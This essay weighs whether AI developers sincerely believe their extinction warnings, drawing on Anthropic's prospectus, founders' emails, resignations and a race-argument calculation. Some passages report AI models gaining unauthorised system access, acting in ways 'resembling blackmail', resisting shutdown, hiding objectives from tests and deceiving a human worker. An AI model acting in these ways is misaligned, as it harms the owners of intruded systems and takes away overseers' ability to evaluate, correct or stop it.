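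The sentence does not attribute these concerns to anyone or commit Anthropic to sharing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this his first criticism in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He wrote that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as routine, and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

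The prospectus is mild compared with Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, or with what Anthropic's own staff had said a few weeks earlier. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. As quoted by The State of AI, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

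Anthropic was more direct about what its models had already done, disclosing that four of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, it also described behaviour "resembling blackmail" and attempts to resist shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

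Some of Anthropic's admissions concern its ability to tell whether its models are safe. Models may detect that they are being tested, which the company called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". They have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company's measurements of alignment may become less reliable. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken the work meant to catch it or introduce flaws into its successors' training.

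Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, to cover. Anthropic was telling shareholders that they might bear the loss. General Electric told Congress much the same about insuring reactors in the 1950s, when it wanted a limit on liability.

### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

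Human extinction is an odd risk to disclose to investors, because it would destroy every investment and so gives them no reason to prefer one share to another. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked in September how the companies' lawyers would handle "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic moved quickly from the risk to humanity to the risk to its own finances. It said that a serious accident involving any advanced AI, even a competitor's, could damage the industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Those events could ruin an AI company while leaving the rest of the stock market intact.

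Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes that AI companies write a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is really about the law. The SEC asks what could make the shares a bad investment, so a company need not list a harm that falls entirely on other people and never leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer for the company. Anthropic went somewhat beyond this requirement by warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "harm society", a risk that none of the 200 companies in the MIT FutureTech study acknowledged.

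### Does a legally required warning show belief?

Before the filing, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with little consequence, and that a prospectus would be different because directors sign it and investors can sue over it. This is a good argument about statements of fact, because Anthropic would have exposed itself to lawsuits if it had misdescribed its models' intrusions or hidden a serious one. Readers therefore have reason to trust what it disclosed about them.

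The argument is much weaker for the sentence on extinction. Nobody can sue a company because an extinction it warned of didn't happen, and careful lawyers would have advised including the sentence even if all of Anthropic's managers privately thought it absurd. Amodei had given his odds of catastrophe in public, and Hubinger had written "we". If a disaster destroyed the share price, investors would ask why the prospectus had left out a danger that the company's own leaders talked about. In that sense, the earlier voluntary warnings made the legal one necessary. Critics add that a frightening prospectus may help to sell the shares.

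Legal caution can't be the whole explanation. The US-listed companies in the MIT FutureTech study write their annual reports under much the same rules, with equally cautious lawyers, but at most two of the 13 large developers mentioned misalignment in any document the researchers read. Either Anthropic's managers take the danger more seriously than their counterparts, or they have said publicly that they take it seriously too often to leave it out.

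The parts of the prospectus that might put off investors are better evidence of what the managers believe, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety research are unclear and that this work competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. A company with no interest in safety would have had little reason to spend the money. But Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends. It had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. In the prospectus, it also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and it had released one of them ten days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace.

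## Why would people who fear a technology build it?

Several founders of today's AI companies feared AI before they had a product to sell. Their early interviews and emails show how they came to think building it was the responsible thing to do.

### Founders who were already worried

Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in London two years later. In a 2011 interview he described AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked about the consequences of badly made AI, he put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried that by the time most researchers noticed the danger, companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

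Some of DeepMind's early money came through people with the same worries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who thought AI could destroy humanity, hosted an annual conference on the subject. Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. When Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million, it agreed to create a safety and ethics review board, as NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported at the time. Legg kept raising the danger with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking with him made her worry about her children's future.

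OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. Its founders' emails became public through co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and the company. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would be owned by a non-profit and support all regulation. A month later he added that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built. In an email that November, which OpenAI itself has published, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

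The emails are useful evidence because their writers did not expect the public to read them. Altman did have a reason to dwell on his fear of AI, since he was writing to a rich man who shared it and whose money he wanted. But he had expressed the same fear on his blog three months before the first of these emails, when he had no AI company to promote.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements about how much care the work needed, among other things. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), he has indicated that he joined the AI race because it would happen even without him.

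In 2010 few scientists expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. Anyone who thought it impossible had no reason to fear it or to found a company to build it. The people who feared AI and the people who built it therefore came from the same small group who took it seriously, which makes the overlap between them less surprising.

Others in that small number drew the opposite conclusion. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his plan to keep making AI models larger. If their account is right, the founders heard the main objection before they went ahead.

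### The race argument in numbers

Altman's first email is an early version of the race argument, that careful developers should build dangerous AI because somebody will build it anyway. It has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI even if we do not.
2. The risk of disaster depends on who is in the lead.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would lead in our place.
4. We have a realistic chance of leading.
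5. Our joining will not speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit.

The first premise is strong for one company acting alone and weaker for all of them acting together. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only one company stopped, its rivals would presumably catch up sooner. But they describe the race as a collective action problem, in which each developer may prefer that everyone stop but gain nothing by stopping alone. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and let inspectors monitor the chips. They concede that the political will for this does not exist.

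The second premise fails if a developer's caution makes little difference to the outcome. A cautious company and a reckless one might both lose control of a superintelligence if neither knew how to align it. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a cautious company would not make the outcome safer by winning the race.

A small calculation shows how the premises interact. Suppose the chance of disaster is *p* if the careful developer leads and *P* if anyone else does. The careful developer has a chance *s* of leading if it enters. Its entry adds *a* to the risk by speeding up the race. If it stays out, there is a chance *r* that nobody builds the technology at all. The risk of disaster is then:

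- if it stays out: (1 − r)P
- if it enters: sp + (1 − s)P + a

Entering gives the lower risk only if

s(P − p) > a + rP

The left side is the chance of leading multiplied by the reduction in risk from better leadership. The right side is the harm from a faster race (*a*) plus the lost chance of preventing the technology altogether (*rP*). With s = 30%, P = 20%, p = 10% and r = 5%, the left side is 3 percentage points and *rP* is 1 point, so entry helps only if *a* is below 2 points. The table changes one assumption at a time.

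| Assumption | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it enters, before adding *a* | Room for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19% | 17% | 2 points |
| Chance of leading is 10%, not 30% | 19% | 19% | None |
| Risk under careful leadership is 16%, not 10% | 19% | 18.8% | 0.2 points |
| Staying out prevents the technology with a chance of 20%, not 5% | 16% | 17% | None; entry adds risk |

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures are only illustrations. They show that a founder can accept that AI is coming and that some companies are more careful than others, and still be wrong to enter. In the first case, the benefit of entering is at most two points out of 19, and fairly small errors in the assumptions would eliminate it.

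The founders' emails give some evidence about *a*, the effect of a new entrant on the speed of the race. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Two months later he told co-founder Greg Brockman that they must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Within weeks of its launch, a project meant to make AI safer was bidding up salaries and adding urgency to the race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 then pushed much larger companies to hurry. This evidence can't be converted into percentage points of risk, but it is hard to argue that *a* was zero.

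The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but a race may make the careful developer less careful. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he expected it might, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners" or skip oversight steps.

### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

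The third premise is the easiest for a founder to get wrong. People tend to trust their own intentions more than those of strangers, and the founders of these companies often distrusted one another. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", though Legg had been warning of extinction for years. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk in an email that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with AI. For the same reason, they refused to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Amodei's group later left OpenAI, and Musk founded another AI company.

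Suppose three companies all believe the figures in the first row of the table, and each adds 1.5 points of risk by speeding up the race. Each sincerely expects its entry to lower the risk by half a point overall, so all three enter, and none is reckless by its own standards. If none is more careful than its rivals, the risk doesn't depend on who leads. It is then 20% plus three times 1.5 points, or 24.5%. If all three had stayed out, it would have been at most 20%.

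Defenders of the race argument can answer that bias does not make a belief false. Some developers probably are more careful than others, and if the more careful ones always withdrew out of modesty, only the less careful ones would remain. That is fair, but a founder cannot use it to show that his own company is one of the careful ones. Outside checks would help more. Amodei's offer to give evaluators employee-level access matters because it lets somebody else judge whether Anthropic is as careful as it thinks.

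A careful company may also make its rivals safer by publishing safety methods that they copy, which lowers *P* even if the company never leads. In the first row of the table, if the company's entry cut *P* from 20% to 19%, the risk would fall by a further 0.7 points. Competition could equally raise *P*, if rivals respond to a new entrant by testing less. If *P* rose to 22%, the risk with entry would be 18.4% before adding *a*, and most of the benefit would be lost.

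In 2011, Legg made a different case for building. He saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody could make a machine safe without understanding how it would work. Fifteen years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that researchers need more powerful AI to make its successors safe. Nolan (2026) reports, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, that in the same blog post Pachocki called racing towards self-improving models risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. The need for strong models is a good reason to give safety researchers access to them, but a weaker reason for a company to build one first, since researchers could also study a model that a competitor had finished a few months earlier.

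### Benefits, curiosity, money and status

People build AI partly because they fear a worse developer, and partly because they hope for its benefits. Hassabis told investors in 2010 that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". He recalled the pitch at Stanford in June 2026 and said that the plan had gone "unbelievably well" (McDowell, 2026). He now wants to build the ultimate tool for science, and his company has given away AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may accept a risk that they would never accept for a better chatbot. Hassabis still has worries, however, and McDowell reports that he also spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies and asked for regulation.

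The benefits make the race argument more persuasive to the people who use it, but they do not resolve the question of consent. Everyone would share the benefits if all went well and the disaster if it did not, but only a few people decide whether to take the risk. Coxon's complaint is partly about this. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thinks private companies should not make such a decision alone.

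Curiosity is hard to separate from the hope of doing good. Legg wrote about superintelligent machines before he had a company, when the subject offered little money or prestige, so he must have found it interesting. Curious people are also tempted to continue after their original reason for the work has gone, as the atomic scientists may have been once Germany surrendered.

Greg Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained, is unusually good evidence about money as a motive. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). When questioned before the trial, he said becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "it definitely mattered". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's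 *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) also quotes his journal from November 2017, where he wrote that taking the non-profit away from Musk to change its legal form would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyers chose these entries to embarrass Brockman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the trial did not settle who was right. Still, a private journal is good evidence of what its writer was thinking about.

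OpenAI's first employees had a better claim to be working for the mission than people who join in 2026, who give up much less money, if any. The founding team received $275,000 a year and a small amount of stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran, to work at a non-profit with no product. In February 2016 Brockman listed what some employees and candidates could earn elsewhere. One member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and a researcher whom OpenAI wanted to hire was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google.

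Status and power may matter as much as money to people who are already rich. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him. They asked whether building AI was truly his "primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They could not tell after working with him for almost two years, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives.

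These motives can also bias the estimates behind the race argument. A founder who wants to build AI for the money, the glory or the science has a reason to overestimate his chance of leading and to underestimate how much he speeds up the race. He can make both mistakes honestly, because he has no measurements to check his estimates against. He can therefore sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still hold a self-serving opinion about what to do.

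### What insiders say in private

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, when he wrote in his resignation post that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Axios quoted him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear privately. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon also said that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

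Coxon had just resigned in protest, but three colleagues who had not resigned backed up his account. The most senior, Evan Hubinger, estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about systems that help to build ever more capable successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

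These statements have limits as evidence. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, and people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that work. Coxon did not name the executives whose private fears he described, so nobody can compare those fears with what the executives say in interviews. Coxon, who has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, also said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", whereas OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

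The belief is also common outside the companies, so they are less likely to have invented it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if somebody builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

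Cigarette and oil companies also knew more than they admitted in public. Although AI executives' public statements are already alarming, the executives resemble those companies in this one respect if Coxon is right. For example, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, when Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he did not mention the threat to human existence that he had written about in 2015. He listed privacy, child safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy instead. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. If his main aim had been to frighten legislators, he would probably have mentioned extinction in his testimony.

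Sincere people can be wrong. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he believes that Coxon acted with good intentions and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views. He thinks they work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement, especially at Anthropic. He adds that many of them bet on AI early and were repeatedly right, which may have made them too confident about their next forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction very likely, agree with him that the sincerity of executives is little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

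### What the believers gave up

A costly signal is better evidence of belief than a statement of worry, because it is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what they say. The clearest examples come from employees who left. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, when investors were expecting to value the company at up to $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares worth millions of dollars so that he could criticise the company.

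Other departures are weaker signals. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, but he was 75 and had already made his career. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Sutskever left the same week and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Both men acted in line with the race argument by moving to a developer they expected to be more careful. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", but Gizmodo found it hard to tell which crises he meant.

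Leike and Coxon resigned because they thought their companies were not acting on the danger the companies talked about. Resignations like these are good evidence that the people who leave sincerely believe in the danger, and may reflect badly on their employers.

Companies give credible evidence that they believe their own warnings mainly by spending on safety and delaying their own work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to research on aligning superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander called the promise "strong evidence" at the time (quoted in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Ilya Sutskever*). But a company gives up nothing until it keeps such a promise. Sutskever and Leike, who were to lead the research, had both left within a year, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Some safety spending also pays for itself, because customers prefer a model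 that follows instructions and does not delete their files. Outsiders can learn much about a company's beliefs only from the safety spending that doesn't attract customers.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a clearer sacrifice. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. If the pause delayed the next release by the same 11 days, about a third of the usual gap between models, a competitor could have used the time to catch up. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's servers that summer, so OpenAI would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and look for the fault even if nobody there feared extinction. Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful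 than Astra, its most capable public model.

Other actions make the companies' warnings seem less sincere, since people would ordinarily expect a company that meant its warnings to keep its promises and release less. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment from its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it will slow development or strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web describes the commitment as unilateral, meaning that it bound Anthropic whatever its competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept releasing stronger models, including after their chief executives asked for a slower pace.

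Someone who accepts the race argument would expect all this. A careful developer that stops alone loses its chance of leading, and *s* falls towards zero, so it should drop promises that its rivals do not match and release enough to pay for the next model. But a company that cared only about revenue would do the same. Continued racing therefore cannot show whether a company believes its own warnings, and defenders of the race argument cannot cite it as evidence of their good faith.

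A company's response to rules that bind every developer is a better test of whether it believes the race argument than its releases are. Following such rules would not hand a careful company's lead to a reckless one, so the race argument gives it little reason to resist them. OpenAI's opposition to California's safety bill in 2024 therefore counts against it more than any particular release does, although a company can also oppose a rule because it is badly written or because foreign rivals would escape it. The open letter of July 2026 counts in favour of the people who signed it, because people caught in a race they disliked would sign such a letter. In it, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the signatories included the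 chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Signing required little of them, however, and a harder test will be how they respond if a government acts on the request.

### Staff, executives and firms

The evidence that people at AI companies believe their own warnings is strongest for safety staff. Several gave up money or a career, and others signed embarrassing statements weeks before their employer was due to sell its shares. There is much less evidence about the thousands of employees who have said nothing.

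The best evidence that executives sincerely fear the technology comes from their early statements. Legg in 2011 and Altman and Musk in 2015 described the danger before they had customers to impress, and it would have been an odd thing to invent. Those statements cannot show whether they would now act on that fear if it meant giving up a fortune. Brockman had no $30 billion stake in 2015, and the sums involved give every founder a reason to find the race argument convincing.

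A firm's conduct depends on its directors, investors, competitors and legal duties as well as on its chief executive's opinions, and lawyers and press officers review its public statements. When Hubinger was writing that AI could kill all humans, Anthropic's spokesperson told City AM that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Both statements can be true, though only Hubinger's would alarm customers.

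OpenAI's history shows that founders' intentions may have little control over what a company does. The founders planned a non-profit whose board could stop a dangerous release, but by 2017 they had concluded that they needed far more money than a non-profit could raise. In November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment research, to the board and its safety committee. Christiano expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and that most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A company indifferent to the danger would probably not have chosen him, but it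 is unclear whether the board could now stop a model that investors wanted released.

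## What do AI developers gain by warning?

A founder who sincerely fears AI can still benefit from saying so. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) says that talk of extinction could help a technology company by making the technology look powerful, encouraging investment, helping with hiring and steering regulation in the company's favour. The paper asserts these benefits without measuring them, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

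### The model OpenAI held back

Critics accused OpenAI of using danger as publicity in February 2019, nearly four years before it launched ChatGPT. It had just announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text coherently for a page or more. AI researchers usually shared their models in full, but OpenAI published only a version 8% of the full model's size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the partial release an experiment and said the company was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of the post's seven authors, later co-founded Anthropic.

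OpenAI gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration of GPT-2, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Some journalists could try a model that most researchers could not examine. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, reported that academic language researchers had responded largely negatively. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

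The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the more substantial complaint that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, so outsiders could not study the dangers or look for remedies. The group added that powerful organisations could recreate the model anyway (EFF). OpenAI had already conceded that others could copy its work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

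OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that OpenAI might change its plan to release the full model if people used the August version, which was about half the size, maliciously. In November OpenAI published the full model with the results of several studies. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. Another research partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had published larger models since August.

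The people involved still disagree about whether the caution made sense. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called it "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with teaching OpenAI to release models gradually. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, said in 2025 that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time, and he accused the company of rewriting history to make caution look excessive. Both sides had a stake in the question, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI, which was by then releasing models quickly, had a reason to play down the case for waiting.

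It is hard to tell whether the warning was a publicity stunt. OpenAI was a non-profit with no product in February 2019, but it set up a profit-making arm the next month and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July, so the attention came at a useful time. But OpenAI had headlines on the first day, and if it had wanted only those, it would not have needed to spend nine months arranging outside studies, some of which made its original fear look exaggerated.

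### Does fear raise a company's value?

According to the marketing explanation, when a company says its technology might end civilisation, listeners conclude that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers pay more for powerful technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark after the 2023 extinction statement that "doomsaying is great marketing". He thought the more immediate effect was that businesses and schools would fear being left behind if they did not adopt AI.

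*AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) makes a similar argument about jobs. Olson observed in April 2026 that talk of extinction had become less common and that executives were now warning about unemployment. Such warnings probably sell AI more directly, since a manager who believes that AI will replace office workers has a reason to buy it. By September, however, Altman and Amodei were both discussing catastrophe again.

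In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called a related habit "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and merely treats them as bad news. For example, a critic who says that a social network can control its users' minds is repeating the network's pitch to advertisers. Vinsel was writing mainly about outside critics, but AI developers are now accused of supplying this kind of criticism themselves. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain examined that suspicion in April 2026, in the article that quoted Emily Bender.

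Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's tests and failures. The card described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have often retold the story. The card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model, which made it look more independent than it was. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are better than any advertising. The omission is stronger evidence for this than the existence of alarming system cards, because companies have other reasons to publish them. A company that hid its test failures would look worse, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish some of this information.

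Investors may also encourage dramatic claims, such as predictions that AI will transform or destroy the world. According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, many investors tell founders to present the most ambitious story they can, because modest ones lose out in competitive funding rounds.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points to the timing. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May an Anthropic warning about self-improving AI appeared on the same day as a report that the company wanted tens of billions more. This timing is weaker evidence of a sales pitch than it looks. Investors negotiate a round of that size for weeks or months, so they had probably agreed on most of the terms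 before the essay came out. Anthropic also warns and raises money so often that some warnings would fall close to a funding round by chance.

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public prompted the same suspicion. Both companies sharpened their warnings in June, within days of announcing their preliminary filings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, told AFP that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash", as The Star reported. In September, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies treated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed new capital.

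Calo describes a strategy of using fear to excite buyers and investors, while Marcus describes one of promising restraint to calm an angry public. A company could pursue both, but almost no statement could disprove a theory that counts both alarming and soothing statements as marketing.

A better test would measure how share prices moved on the day of each warning, as Telang and Wattal's study did for announcements of software flaws. Nobody could do this for the warnings of September 2026 because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares. Their private funding rounds are too rare to replace daily prices, and new models and rising revenue also affect the valuations. The evidence that warnings raise a company's value is therefore mostly a plausible mechanism and a few dates.

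### Why don't other companies copy the tactic?

*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if frightening people were good business, one would expect more companies to do it. It names Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI as developers that do not talk about catastrophe in the same way. The post is right about Meta but wrong about xAI, whose founder has been warning about extinction for over a decade.

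Nvidia's growth is even better evidence that investors did not need warnings of extinction to put money into AI. Lovely (2024) reports in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that Nvidia's market value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. During that time, its chief executive compared AI to a microwave oven.

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought that the warnings were bad for business. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

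One weakness of this reply is that the same tactic may not suit every company. Meta earned its money from advertising and already had a reputation for harming its users, so a warning from Zuckerberg would have invited regulation without making Meta look responsible. A young company with little revenue had more to gain from standing out. If every developer predicted catastrophe, the prediction would no longer set any of them apart.

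The LessWrong post also argues that if warnings were marketing, they should peak when companies are raising money. In October 2024, while Anthropic was seeking investment, Amodei instead published a long essay on how good life with AI could be. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" before it did. He also became more cheerful as OpenAI grew.

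A reader who commented on Lovely's article thought Altman's change of tone supported the marketing explanation. In this reader's view, Altman had exaggerated the danger to win money and support for OpenAI, then played it down once caution hurt the company more than it helped. Lovely largely agreed that some people have exploited these fears cynically, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. The reader's explanation fits Altman's statements up to 2024. It fits 2026 less well, because he returned to dire warnings when OpenAI was larger than ever and had more to lose from a slowdown. Over the whole period, executives have raised money with both cheerful and alarming essays, with no steady pattern over time.

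Warnings also have drawbacks for developers that the marketing explanation tends to leave out. After an outbreak of violence in April 2026, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and said he hoped for fewer explosions in homes. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that he and other AI executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI could kill everyone weeks before the company's share sale. According to Axios, many people read the post as a communications blunder and others as calculated fear marketing. If experienced observers could not tell whether the post had helped or hurt Anthropic, the company could hardly have counted on it to help.

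### Recruits and customers

Warnings may help a developer's hiring more than its valuation. Few people can train the most advanced models, and some of them worry about the consequences of the work. Those who worry have reason to prefer an employer who shares their concern and pays people to study the risks. OpenAI ended its GPT-2 announcement by inviting job applications from people excited about language models and about "thinking through their policy implications". Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows how a reputation for caution can attract a competitor's senior staff.

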